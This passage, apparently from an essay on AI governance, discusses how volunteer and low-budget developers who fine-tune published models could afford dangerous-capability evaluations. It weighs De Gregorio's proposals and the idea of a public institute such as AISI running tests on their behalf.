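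People who produce something powerful with little money, for instance by improving a large model that another company has published, would still have difficulty. A volunteer cannot repeat OpenAI's tests, which had a seven-figure computing budget. De Gregorio suggests controls limited to specific dangerous capabilities, public investment in evaluation, and protection from liability for developers who follow good practice. A public institute such as AISI could run the expensive tests for unpaid developers whose models come near a dangerous threshold, which would answer most of the objection about cost. But volunteers would then have to wait for a government body's verdict before publishing, and some open-source developers would object to that more than to the expense.
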